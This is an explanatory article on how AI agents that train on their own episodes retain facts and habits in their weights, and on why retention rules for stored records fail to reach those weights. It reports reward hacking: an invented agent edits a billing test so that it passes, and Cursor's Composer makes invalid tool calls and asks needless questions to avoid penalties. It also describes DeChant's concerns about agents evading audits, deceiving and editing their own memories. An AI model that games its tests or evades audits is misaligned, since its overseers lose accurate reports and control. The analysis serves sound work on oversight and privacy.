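# Retention rules for AI agents that learn from their own past in their weights

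## Two places where an agent can keep its past

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and calling other software, and using the results to choose its next step. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. An **episode** is one run of an agent on a task or session. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the agent receives a task, reasons over it, calls tools, returns an answer and then resets, losing whatever it gathered. A **trajectory** is the ordered record of what the agent observed, did and was told during an episode.

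An agent that resets will repeat its earlier mistakes, so developers have looked for ways to let it keep its past. They can store that past in two places.

An agent can keep its past in **external memory**, which is text or data stored outside the model until software puts it back into the model's input. A coding agent might save the note "this project uses Python 3.11", and a search tool might paste the note into the prompt a week later. The model itself doesn't change. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) classifies memory by where the information persists, so a retrieved note still counts as external memory while it is in the prompt. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is usually relying on external memory. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories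 and has to check his tattoos. The same article describes the weights of deployed models as frozen, but some products already train on live use.

The other place is the **weights**, the numbers inside a model that training changes and that determine its outputs. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another, and a large model has billions of them. **Parametric memory** is what a model keeps in its weights from its training data. In *The AI Hippocampus*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) call this implicit memory and contrast it with explicit memory, which is held in an outside store that the model can query.

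**Fine-tuning** is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. In **reinforcement learning**, the model makes attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training shifts the weights so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more probable. **Continual learning** is training that goes on after deployment, on data that arrive over time. An **adapter** is a small set of added weights that engineers train while the original model stays fixed. The most common method, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large frozen one. A **checkpoint** is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment.

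A model can use what training has put in its weights without searching for anything, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that the result may generalize beyond the instance that produced it. An external store can return the wrong note or a stale one, and every note takes up room in the prompt. But memory in the weights, or parametric memory, is harder to control. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of memory across several dimensions and rate external memory strongest on provenance, permissions and deletion logs, and parametric memory weakest on audit and deletion. Ding and colleagues write that a written lesson and a change to the weights may hold the same skill, but only the written lesson can be deleted, attributed to a source and rolled back.

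### An example agent

This example and its numbers are invented. A software company runs a coding agent that handles 200 sessions a day. Each night the company trains the model on that day's 200 trajectories by reinforcement learning, saves a checkpoint, and deploys the new weights in the morning. It also keeps the trajectories, and the notes the agent extracts from them, in an external store with a 90-day retention rule. The 90-day figure is realistic. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a memory service for agents that keeps raw events for 90 days by default and allows a range of 7 to 365, according to AWS's *Memory L2 construct*.

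On day 1, in session 117, a developer asks the agent to repair some billing code. An automated test, a short program that checks whether the code gives the right answer, keeps failing. While looking for the cause, the agent opens a log file and reads a line containing a customer's phone number. It does not find the bug and instead edits the test to accept the wrong answer. The test passes, and the scoring procedure, which checks only whether tests pass, records a success.

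The phone number and the test edit could both outlast this session. The phone number is a fact, while editing the test is a way of getting a reward that becomes a habit if training strengthens it.

### What a retention rule does to a stored line

A **retention rule** governs what an operator may keep, for how long, with what record of origin, and how it is to be removed. In a database the rule has something definite to act on. Suppose that the agent's store holds this line from session 117:

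| ID | Created | Content | Source | Customer | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m-0117 | day 1 | "Billing contact: 555-0142" | session 117, billing.log | C-88 | day 91 |

Commercial products use a similar layout. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for agent memories lists an identifier, a creation time, the remembered fact, a scope that separates one user's memories from another's, free-form metadata, and an optional expiry time.

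**Expiry** is removal after a set time, without anyone asking. Each night a job compares the last column with today's date, and on day 91 it removes the line. Products handle expired records differently, so anyone auditing a rule needs to know what theirs does. AWS's raw events expire and are "no longer stored". Mem0, a widely used memory tool, only hides expired records from search results, according to its *Memory Expiration* documentation. The records stay in storage, so the phone number would still be on the company's disks on day 91. Anyone who has a record's ID can still fetch it, and clearing its expiry date returns it to search results. A record never expires if it has no date or has one the software cannot parse. Mem0 recommends scheduling a permanent delete to follow expiry.

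**Provenance** is the record of which episode a memory came from, here the "Source" column. If session 117 later turns out to have gone wrong, one query finds every line that came from it. This works only if the column is filled in consistently. Google Cloud records the creation time automatically but leaves the metadata to the developer, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that stores of extracted facts often keep a claim but drop its source, period of validity and links to supporting episodes.

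**Deletion** is removal on request. When the customer asks, the company deletes line m-0117, or every line where the customer is C-88. The lines from the day's other 199 sessions don't change. Mem0's *Remove Memories Safely* presents both methods, deleting by ID or by a filter on user, agent or run, as a way to honour legal requests for erasure without affecting anyone else's data. AWS's *DeleteMemoryRecord* describes the deleted record as "permanently removed".

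**Inspection** means looking at what the store holds. An auditor can list all its lines, search them for anything that looks like a phone number, and read the results. After a number is deleted, the same search finds nothing, which is good evidence that the number is gone from the store because the search covers all of it.

These operations can leave copies behind. Google Cloud's service saves revisions of each memory, for 365 days unless the developer chooses otherwise, so overwriting the phone number with asterisks could leave the original in an older revision. A summary written from the log line is a separate record, so deleting the line will not delete the summary unless somebody has linked them. But a careful engineer can find and fix these faults with the same four operations, because revisions and summaries are records too. Tools now exist to do this systematically. *MemArchitect*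 (2026), for example, proposes a software layer that enforces policies on decay, lineage and privacy for an agent's memories, and deliberately keeps that job separate from the model's weights.

### DeChant's four principles

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) makes the same separation and is the most explicit attempt to describe safe memory for an agent. Chad DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, names four dangers of episodic memory, which is an agent's memory of particular events it took part in.

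An agent that remembers its actions and what it told people about them can keep up a more elaborate deception. It may retain information that its user would rather it didn't keep, and a spouse, a company or a government could use a household robot's memories to spy on people. It may also learn patterns in the timing or content of safety audits and use them to evade the audits. Its memories may also affect its behaviour in unforeseen ways. DeChant imagines a robot that watches its owner borrow sugar from the flat next door. When later asked to bake, the robot walks into the neighbour's flat itself, because it missed that the owner had first asked permission.

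Much of this is conjecture, as DeChant concedes. On deception, he cites an experiment in which GPT-4, pressured to act illegally in a simulation, deceived strategically about three times as often with a text scratchpad as without one. A scratchpad that lasts for one task is a poor stand-in for memory that lasts for months. Still, the sugar example is nearly enough on its own to justify caution. Session 117 is similar, because the agent takes from an episode a lesson that its owner would never have endorsed.

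DeChant also sees benefits. Good records of what an agent did would help people to monitor it, control it and explain its behaviour. So he does not want to abolish episodic memory, and proposes four principles for building it:

1. People who use the agent should be able to read and understand what it remembers.
2. "Users should be able to add or delete memories."
3. Users should be able to "isolate and detach" memories from the rest of the system.
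4. "Memories should not be editable by AI agents."

How much of this presupposes a separate store? The demand for detachable memories plainly does. DeChant writes that memories must be in a format that can be "cleanly separated from the rest of the system's architecture", and an experience that training has spread through the weights is not in such a format. (An adapter is a partial exception, because engineers can unplug it, though only as a whole.)

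Letting users delete an agent's memories requires a separate store in practice, though not by definition. DeChant argues that memories should be detachable because users should be able to delete them, and memories spread through many parts of a system would be hard to remove. He considers **unlearning** as an alternative, which means changing trained weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, but he judges the available techniques not yet reliable.

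The ban on editing by the agent is harder to apply. DeChant worries that an agent whose reward depends on what it reports from memory might find it easier to change the memory than its conduct. With a database, the company can withhold write permission. The example agent has no permission to write to its own weights either, so it complies on a literal reading. But the ban relies on acting and writing to memory being separate operations. They are not separate in this agent, because its conduct supplies the training data, and whatever it does to earn a high score today helps shape the model the company deploys tomorrow.

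Readability is the only property that memories could keep without a separate store. DeChant accepts memories that people can read indirectly, through summaries or questions in ordinary language, and people can question a model trained on its own past. But he also wants the answers to be accurate, and he wants users to be able to search an agent's memories to find out whether it has ever done a certain thing. Users can search the example agent's database line by line, but its weights contain no list of episodes to search.

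DeChant did not need to settle these cases, because he assumed that an agent accumulates episodic memories only "after training is complete". He allows that somebody might one day store them throughout a model, and that unlearning might then help if it improves. Under a strict reading of his principles, the company should not run its nightly update at all. That position is coherent, and it would preserve an advantage to which he gives some weight. An agent with internet access can look up almost anything except its own history, so whoever controls the memory store can decide what the agent knows about itself. Once the history is in the weights, closing the store no longer withholds it.

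### Day 91

DeChant borrows psychology's distinction between episodic memory of events, semantic memory of facts, and procedural memory of how to do things. The 90-day rule applies to the record of an event. Training may have taken a fact and a procedure from session 117, and both can persist without that record. Similarly, a person can know a phone number without remembering where they saw it, or have a bad habit without remembering when it started.

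By the morning of day 91, the company has run 90 updates on 18,000 sessions. The first update used session 117 directly, and each of the other 89 started from weights that the first had already changed. The retention job then runs as designed. It deletes the trajectory, the log line inside it and line m-0117, and the auditor's search for the phone number returns nothing. The model goes back to work on the billing code with the same weights it had an hour before, so the job has not removed anything they retained from session 117.

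## How episodes are written into the weights

The example company knows how session 117 reached its model because it trains once a night, on a batch of 200 trajectories that it still has on file the next morning. Other agents can be harder to audit. Some change their weights halfway through a task, and in one design a second network produces the new weights, with no training after deployment. Anyone writing a retention rule first has to find every path from an episode to the weights, and identify what text or signal enters each path and who or what selects it.

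### Notes the agent writes and then trains on

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, which engineers call its context, and a long task fills it up. The usual remedy is to have the agent write a summary, clear the context and carry on with the summary in the prompt. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, put the agent's notes into an adapter instead. Their system, TMEM, runs as a loop:

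1. The agent works normally until its context passes a set length, which was 12,288 tokens in one experiment. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
2. The software adds an instruction to turn the session so far into question-and-answer pairs, covering facts, preferences, plans and lessons for later.
3. The system trains a LoRA adapter on the pairs, so that the model tends to give the answer when it meets the question.
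4. It clears the context, and it doesn't carry the pairs forward as text either.
5. The agent continues the task, and its next actions come from the base model plus the adapter.

Write θ₀ for the base weights and Δ for the adapter, so that the agent acts with weights θ₀ + Δ. For each weight matrix W that TMEM adapts, with B and A as the adapter's two thin matrices, the adapted matrix is:

W′ = W + BA

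The system computes A before the episode, from the directions in which W acts most strongly, and then leaves it alone. B starts at zero, so the agent begins every episode as the unmodified base model. Each training step changes only B:

B ← B − η ∇L(B)

Here L measures how improbable the written answers are under the adapted model, ∇L(B) is the direction in which L rises fastest as B changes, and η is the step size, 0.0005. Each write makes five passes through the pairs, and a second write starts from the B that the first one produced. The adapter has rank 6, so its thin matrices are six numbers wide, and it modifies only the feed-forward parts of the network's last four layers.

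Ren and colleagues tested this on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TMEM scored 41.24. The best competitor with text memory, which keeps rewriting a summary in the prompt, scored 36.45. On LoCoMo, a second conversational test, the top two methods scored almost the same, at 25.72 and 25.66.

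The form of the training text mattered more than the choice between prompt and weights. When Ren and colleagues trained the adapter on the raw session text, the LongMemEval-S score fell to 10.37. Training it on free-form summaries gave 35.44, slightly worse than leaving a summary in the prompt. So the advantage over text memory depends on the question-and-answer format, which suits a benchmark made of questions. On search tasks with several sub-questions, which are closer to what agents usually do, TMEM led by about two points with the same model.

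For retention, the important fact is that the agent writes its own training data. Suppose the example agent ran TMEM. Session 117 might then produce these two pairs, which are invented:

- "What is the phone number of the billing contact?" "555-0142."
- "How do I get the billing test to pass?" "Change the value it expects."

Both would meet TMEM's instructions, which call for concise answers that the session directly supports. The instructions don't tell the agent to leave out personal data or check whether a lesson is good.

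Ren and colleagues then use reinforcement learning to shape what the agent writes. They train the base weights on complete episodes, with the final score as the only reward, and treat note-writing as one more action, so a set of pairs is rewarded if the task later goes well. This phase added 4.92 F1 on LongMemEval-S, against gains of 3.26 and 3.34 for the two text-memory systems. This training favours any note that raises the score, so if remembering a phone number helps the agent answer correctly, the agent will get better at writing down phone numbers.

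This phase also writes data into the weights, and its changes to θ₀ remain when the adapter starts from zero in the next episode. Ren and colleagues ran the phase on existing research data. An operator who ran it on live episodes would write each one into the weights twice, and would need a rule for both writes.

The pairs are the last human-readable form of what the adapter is about to learn. An operator who wants a record of the pairs has to save them before step 4.

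### A memory state that becomes an adapter

TMEM's adapter serves one episode. *RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) carries memory from one session to the next without any training after deployment.

RPMem has three parts besides the model that answers the user. An encoder reads the transcript of a session and turns it into a block of numbers, which has the same size however long the session was. A gate merges this block into a running state that stands for all the sessions so far. A decoder then converts the state into a LoRA adapter for the answering model. If q is the block from the new session and h the running state, the merge is:

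h_new = z × h_old + (1 − z) × q

The multiplication works entry by entry. The gate computes z from the old state and the new block, and every entry of z lies between 0 and 1. Where z is 0.9, the new state keeps nine tenths of the old entry and takes one tenth of the new one.

Zhao and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder to make the model with the adapter but no transcript predict the same next words as the model with the transcript. They then train the gate on sample tasks from the intended use. None of these parts changes after deployment. Writing a session takes one pass through the networks, which takes 0.043 seconds once a user has 64 sessions, while Mem0 took 12.6 seconds to update its text store.

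A rule that restricts "training on user data" might not cover RPMem, because nobody trains on the user's sessions, even though those sessions determine some of the weights the model uses to answer. A safer wording would cover any weights that depend on an episode, however they were produced.

The running state is stored as one item per user, so an operator can delete all of it at once, much like a database record. But nobody can read it, and it has no separate part for each session. At 64 sessions it took up 36.6 MiB, about 265 times as much as the plain text of the same sessions.

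Old sessions fade because every merge multiplies their share by z. If z were always 0.9, a session would keep 35% of its original share after ten more sessions and 0.2% after sixty. The gate sets the pace of this apparent expiry, and it learned that pace from how useful memories were on its training tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that sessions that introduced a new kind of preference survived better than those that added detail to a known one, by a factor of 1.31 after one update and 6.64 after sixty. A session's shrinking share does not show that its content has gone. The system answered 86.7% of questions correctly right after the relevant event and 86.5% after the sessions that followed.

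User memories can survive a change of model, so an operator can't assume that retiring a model deletes them. A LoRA adapter normally works only with the model it was made for, so a company that retires the model also retires the adapter. RPMem, however, keeps the running state and swaps in a new decoder. In one test, Zhao and colleagues replaced a 4-billion-weight model with an 8-billion-weight one partway through the users' histories, kept updating the same state, and measured 85.4% accuracy afterwards.

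On PERMA, a test of whether an agent keeps track of a user's preferences across sessions, RPMem scored 85.5%, against 72.5% for a model with the full history in its prompt. On another preference test, RPMem was well behind the best text memory after 10 intervening turns (69.8% against 81.3%) and slightly ahead after 300. Zhao and colleagues recommend stored text for questions that need exact evidence and a source. Their results mostly concern preferences, so we can infer little from them about whether the state would hold a phone number exactly.

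### One user's corrections

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. Two research projects from March 2026 train the model behind it while its owner uses it.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that almost every action an agent takes gets a reaction, such as a user's reply, a passing test or an error from a command. A second model, the judge, extracts up to two training signals from each action and its reaction.

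One signal is a scalar reward, a single number for the whole turn. The judge votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. A user who says thanks produces a +1, and a user who has to repeat the request produces a −1.

A score of −1 doesn't specify what the agent should have done. If the user writes that the agent should have looked at the file first, the judge condenses this into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and has the same model rescore its original answer, token by token. The hint makes some tokens more probable and others less. Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without the hint towards those it gives with it. Engineers call this distillation, with the hinted model as teacher and the unhinted model as student. The training data here is **on-policy**, meaning that it was generated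 by the same version of the model that is being trained. After training, the model should behave as if the hint were still in the prompt.

OpenClaw-RL adds the two signals with equal weight. The scalar reward is available for every turn the judge scores, while hints are rarer but carry far more information. Hints can also be unstable, and some change a token's probability so much that Wang and colleagues had to cap the effect.

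OpenClaw-RL's server sorts every request into one of two classes. Main-line turns, which are the agent's main replies and the results of its tools, become training samples. Side turns, such as auxiliary queries and organizing memory, go to the model but produce no training data. Wang and colleagues introduced this sorting to get suitable samples, but it also works as a retention rule because it determines which parts of an episode can reach the weights. Under this rule, the turn in session 117 when the agent opened the billing log would become a training sample. Since OpenClaw-RL trains after every 16 samples, one busy session could supply most of an update. In the example company's nightly batch, by contrast, session 117 is one trajectory in 200.

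The experiment used simulated users. A language model played a student who didn't want homework to look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply suited its user three sessions running, although the opening message never mentioned the preference. These are the averages:

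| Method | Three users share one model | One model per user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL, rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, text memory | 14.5 | 15.1 |

The headline figure of 10.3 sessions comes from the shared model. With a separate model for each user, training the weights took as long as keeping notes in Mem0. The count seems to be per user, in which case the shared model had seen about thirty sessions by the time it suited everyone. Wang and colleagues suspect that sharing helped because the three goals are related. The preferences were also crude, since the assistant counted grading as detailed if the reply had at least 100 tokens. The result still makes retention rules harder to write, because the arrangement that learned fastest also mixes three people's corrections in the same weights.

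*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles failures and successes differently. When the agent fails, another model reads the trajectory and writes a short instruction, called a skill, such as making a backup before changing a file. Skills go into the prompts of later tasks as text. The remaining trajectories go into a buffer for reinforcement learning, which updates a LoRA adapter using scores from a judge model. Updates run only when the owner is away: during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or when the owner's calendar shows a meeting.

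MetaClaw labels every trajectory with the version number of the skill library the agent was using at the time. When the library changes, the system discards all older trajectories, because their rewards reflect how the agent behaved before it was corrected. This is meant to keep the training data good, but it resembles a retention rule for episodes waiting for training.

Session 117 shows how the sorting can go wrong. The scoring procedure recorded it as a success because the edited test passed. Unless MetaClaw's judge noticed the edit, the trajectory would join the buffer and be trained into the weights. If the agent had failed without editing the test, the lesson would have gone into a text file that anyone could read and delete.

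MetaClaw also has an indirect path from failed episodes to the weights. A failed episode stays out of the buffer, but the skill drawn from it is in the prompt during later tasks, and the system trains on those tasks. Xia and colleagues think the model absorbs the skills this way. Over 14 simulated workdays, the share of file-editing tasks that the agent completed rose from about 9% in the first four days to 100% on days 12 and 14. They infer the absorption from the shape of that curve, which may have another explanation. Even if it does, the path exists, because whatever is in the prompt can influence the actions on which the system later trains.

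The same path exists at the example company. Suppose it had kept session 117 out of training but left line m-0117, the note with the phone number, in its external store. On day 40 the agent retrieves the note for another billing task. The number is now part of that task's trajectory, which the company trains on the same night. To keep an episode out of the weights, the company must also exclude any later episode that used notes from the first one.

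Given these complications, an operator might prefer to keep everything as text. MetaClaw provides some evidence that this would sacrifice performance on jobs the agent has to execute without a single mistake. On a harder simulation of 30 workdays, the model Kimi K2.5 fully completed 2.0% of the file tasks. Adding skills, which are written advice, left this at 2.0%, and adding weight updates as well raised it to 16.5%. However, only one model received both, and Xia and colleagues warn that gains on tasks they wrote themselves may not carry over to real work.

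### Every user's sessions at once

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in agents and its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains Composer on its customers' sessions. Of the systems described so far, this one is the most like the example company's nightly update, but at a far larger scale.

Software in the editor records how users respond to what the agent does. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions with the current checkpoint, converts the responses into rewards, and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then tests whether the new checkpoint has become worse at anything, and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. At that pace, a 90-day retention period would span as many as 430 updates,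 compared with 90 at the example company.

Cursor keeps the cycle short so that its data stay on-policy or nearly on-policy. Rewards earned by an older version are a poorer guide to what the current model should change, and training on them raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The signal is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a very large batch. One session is therefore a tiny fraction of what goes into a checkpoint, but we can't infer from this how much of the session the weights retain.

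Cursor checked whether the training worked with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. With Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report no sample sizes or margins of error. The improvements are modest, but would be worth having if they came several times a day.

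They also report two cases of **reward hacking**, where a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

The first involved tool calls. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, and so avoided the penalty. Training never rewarded these calls, but it probably made them more likely indirectly. On difficult tasks, most of the model's genuine attempts were penalized and became less probable. Because probabilities must add up to one, invalid calls, the only option that training never penalized, became more probable. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

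Cursor's seemingly routine rule for discarding data changed what the model did, which matters to anyone who plans to exclude certain episodes from training. Suppose the example company excludes every session that contains customer data. If an agent opens a customer file before a difficult repair, a failure on that repair will never count against it, so training could make the agent open such files more often.

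In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much, and without intervention the rate of editing falls steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

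Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more of a risk but also harder to get away with. Users who need working code complain when a model cheats, which doesn't happen in a simulated test, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. That is plausible for faults that users notice. In session 117, however, the developer sees the test pass, keeps the edit and sends no dissatisfied message, so the session went well by both of the behavioural measures in Cursor's A/B test.

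In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, recorded shortly after the launch of Composer 2, the model's research lead, Federico Cassano, confirmed that Cursor was still updating the model from live use and releasing a new version "every few hours". He expected the time between releases to shorten for now and later lengthen, because agents will take on longer tasks and users will take longer to react.

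The interview also shows that live sessions are a small part of Composer's training. Cassano explained that live sessions can't produce a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback. Composer first learns in simulated sessions. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies the infrastructure, called live training the "cherry on top". He pointed out that in simulation the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times and the results can be compared, while a real user's request yields a single attempt.

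Dzhulgakov also said that the model takes up about a terabyte, so sending all of it to distant data centres after every step would be slow. Fireworks sends only the changes, which may be a twentieth of that size, and according to Cassano live training relies on the same technology. A company with such a system could keep an exact list of which weights changed in each update. An auditor might hope to use that list, but it wouldn't show which user's session caused the changes.

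For its next model, Cursor adopted distillation from hints. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the training system inserts a short hint at the turn where the model made a mistake and moves the model towards what it would have done with that hint. This is very close to OpenClaw-RL's method, but Cursor describes it as part of the training run before release and doesn't mention using it on live sessions. Cursor's product page for the model still has a line about shipping improved checkpoints several times a day, but the line reads like the summary of the earlier post and may not be a new statement.

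Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had acquired it, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. Neither source mentions live training, so customers will have to ask whether it continues.

### How common is this?

Most deployed agents probably don't learn in this way yet. Xia and colleagues describe agents in use as "largely static", trained once and then served unchanged, and Transformer's explainer from January 2026 also describes frozen weights. But Xia and colleagues' description comes from the introduction to a research paper, and such remarks can miss what companies do. For example, Wang and colleagues write that no existing system for training agents learns live from users' reactions, which is hard to reconcile with Cursor's account. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor had used the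 method on the model behind its Tab autocomplete before applying it to Composer.

Of the five systems in this section, only Cursor's, a specialized product for software engineering inside one editor, has a published record of training on real customers at scale. The other four are research systems that their developers tested on benchmarks or simulated users, although the code for several is public and anyone with a suitable computer could run it on real people. This evidence doesn't establish that general-purpose frontier agents, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, continually update their weights from deployment. It doesn't rule that out either, because providers don't have to announce such updates in a research paper.

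Sessions can also reach the weights by a slower path that is easily confused with continual updating. A provider can keep a model's weights fixed while it is in service, collect users' sessions, and train the next model on a selection of them. The provider could truthfully call the current model's weights frozen, even though the selected sessions would shape the next model's weights months later.

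Composer 2 is an example of how large this periodic training can be. Cassano said that before the release, Cursor took an open model, Kimi K2.5, trained it on a great deal of code, and then ran reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. When the interviewer suggested that Cursor's position gives it enough coding data to train at almost the scale of a model's original training, he agreed in one word, without saying how much of the code came from customers.

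Periodic training also creates a copy that a retention job may not cover. Suppose the example company stopped its nightly updates and on day 60 exported two months of trajectories into a dataset for next year's model. On day 91 the retention job would delete session 117 from the store, but the dataset would still contain it, and so would any model the company later trained on that dataset. An auditor therefore has to ask a provider both whether any weights change while a model is in service and whether any session from that service can end up in a later model's training data.

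## What an update keeps: facts, habits and unwanted traits

In session 117, the example company's agent read a phone number and edited a test. Whether the model retains either after the nightly update depends largely on the **loss**, the quantity that training reduces, because it determines which parts of a trajectory the model learns to produce.

### What the loss covers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example text. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, write the loss as:

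L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the input, y_t is the token at position t of the target text, and p is the probability the model gives that token, given the input and the earlier target tokens. The sum covers only the target, and leaving out the input is called **loss masking**. The model still processes the masked text, which still affects how the weights change, but the model isn't trained to predict it.

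An agent's trajectory mixes text the agent wrote with text it read. If a company uses the whole trajectory as the training target, it trains the model to predict the contents of log files, including any phone numbers in them. If it masks the tool results, it trains the model to predict only the agent's own messages and commands.

Most reinforcement learning works on the agent's own text. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model makes several attempts at the same question. Each attempt i gets a reward r_i, which the algorithm converts into an advantage:

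A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. The loss covers only tokens that the model generated, and engineers normally mask the tool results between them. In session 117, the loss includes the command that edited the test but not the line from the billing log.

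### Facts the model has read

Models can still retain something from masked text. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. People's names appeared only in the inputs. The researchers gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it produced that name. Llama 3.2 1B produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, the count rose from 25 to 91 after fine-tuning, although the number of different names stayed at 15. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the same count fell from 83 to 48.

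So the trace is irregular and often small. The number of times a name appeared in the data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more.

Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI studied secrets that count toward the training loss. They used **canaries**, made-up secrets that an auditor plants in training data to test whether the model later reveals them. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify questions from bank customers. Each canary paired a customer's name with a four-digit code, and the target answer always contained the code. In one version of the data the question also contained the code, and in the other "[redacted]" replaced it in the question.

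After training they hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. If the true code has rank r, its exposure is:

exposure = log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r

A code ranked first in the list has the maximum exposure, 13.29, while one in the middle, the position expected by chance, has an exposure of 1. Median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the question had hidden the code, but was still below 1.2 after 64 when the question had shown it.

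The difference comes from what the model has to learn to lower its loss. When the code is in the question, the model can copy it. Models trained this way copied the new code every time Schwarzschild and colleagues swapped in a different one. Without the code in the question, the model can lower its loss only by storing the link between the customer and the code.

This means careless redaction can be worse than none. Suppose the example company masks tool results and runs a filter that blanks the phone number in the billing log, but the filter misses a later message in which the agent repeats the number. The model now has to memorize the number, which it could otherwise have copied from the log.

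There is no fixed number of times a detail must appear in training before a model retains it. In Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned to rewrite emails, canaries that appeared twice stayed at chance level when every canary appeared twice, but rose well above chance when other canaries in the same data appeared up to 64 times. In a model that reads screenshots, one appearance of a hidden code moved the median code to about 1,160th place out of 20,000, and to about 160th when the data also held canaries with 8 or 16 appearances. A session that enters training once can therefore leave a measurable trace, though usually a weak one.

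The timing of the appearances also matters. With a constant learning rate (the size of each training step), eight appearances in the first fifth of GPT-OSS-20B's training gave a median exposure of 3.68, and eight in the last fifth gave 13.29. When the learning rate shrank towards the end of training, early appearances gave the higher median exposure, 8.76 compared with 1.32 for late ones.

If a company trains at a constant rate every night, later updates may not remove what the model learned from old sessions. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports that when a model fine-tuned on emails was then trained further on general instructions, most of the personal data remained extractable. The model was unusual in that it fills gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right, so the result may not carry over exactly to other models.

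### How much an adapter can hold

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers*, measured how much exact text fits in an adapter. They trained LoRA adapters on two 8-billion-weight models and varied the adapter's rank r (its width) and the length ℓ of the text. The fall in loss followed what they call the Parametric Memory Law:

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

C, α and β are positive constants, and b is an offset, all fitted to the model and the data. A wider adapter lowers the loss further, and a longer text reduces the gain per token. The formula explained more than 98% of the variation in every setting. But the researchers left out cases where the final loss was 0.69 or less, so the formula describes only incomplete memories.

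That cut-off comes from greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token. If the correct token has a probability above 0.5, the model is certain to pick it, because no other token can be more probable. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Below 0.5, the model may pick a wrong token, and one wrong token can make the rest of the output wrong too. Xu and colleagues found many cases in which the average loss was close to zero but the model reproduced almost none of the text.

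An auditor can misread a model's failure to reproduce a phone number, because the result depends on how the model's tokens are chosen. For example, a model might give six of the number's seven digits a probability of 0.95 each, but give the remaining digit only 0.3 and a wrong digit in its place 0.6. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it will never produce the number. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities will produce it with probability 0.95⁶ × 0.3, or about 22% of the time.

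One of the tests, PhoneBook, consists of names and phone numbers. The table shows the percentage of numbers each model reproduced exactly after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Adapter rank | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 55.5 | 84.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 18.7 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 47.0 | 59.3 |

A low rank is an unreliable privacy control. It limits how many numbers the adapter holds, but nobody chooses which ones, and the limit depends on the training method. When Xu and colleagues concentrated training on tokens still below the 0.5 threshold, Llama reached 100% at rank 64. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports a test with names and ID numbers in which LoRA fine-tuning led to about as much memorization as fine-tuning without LoRA.

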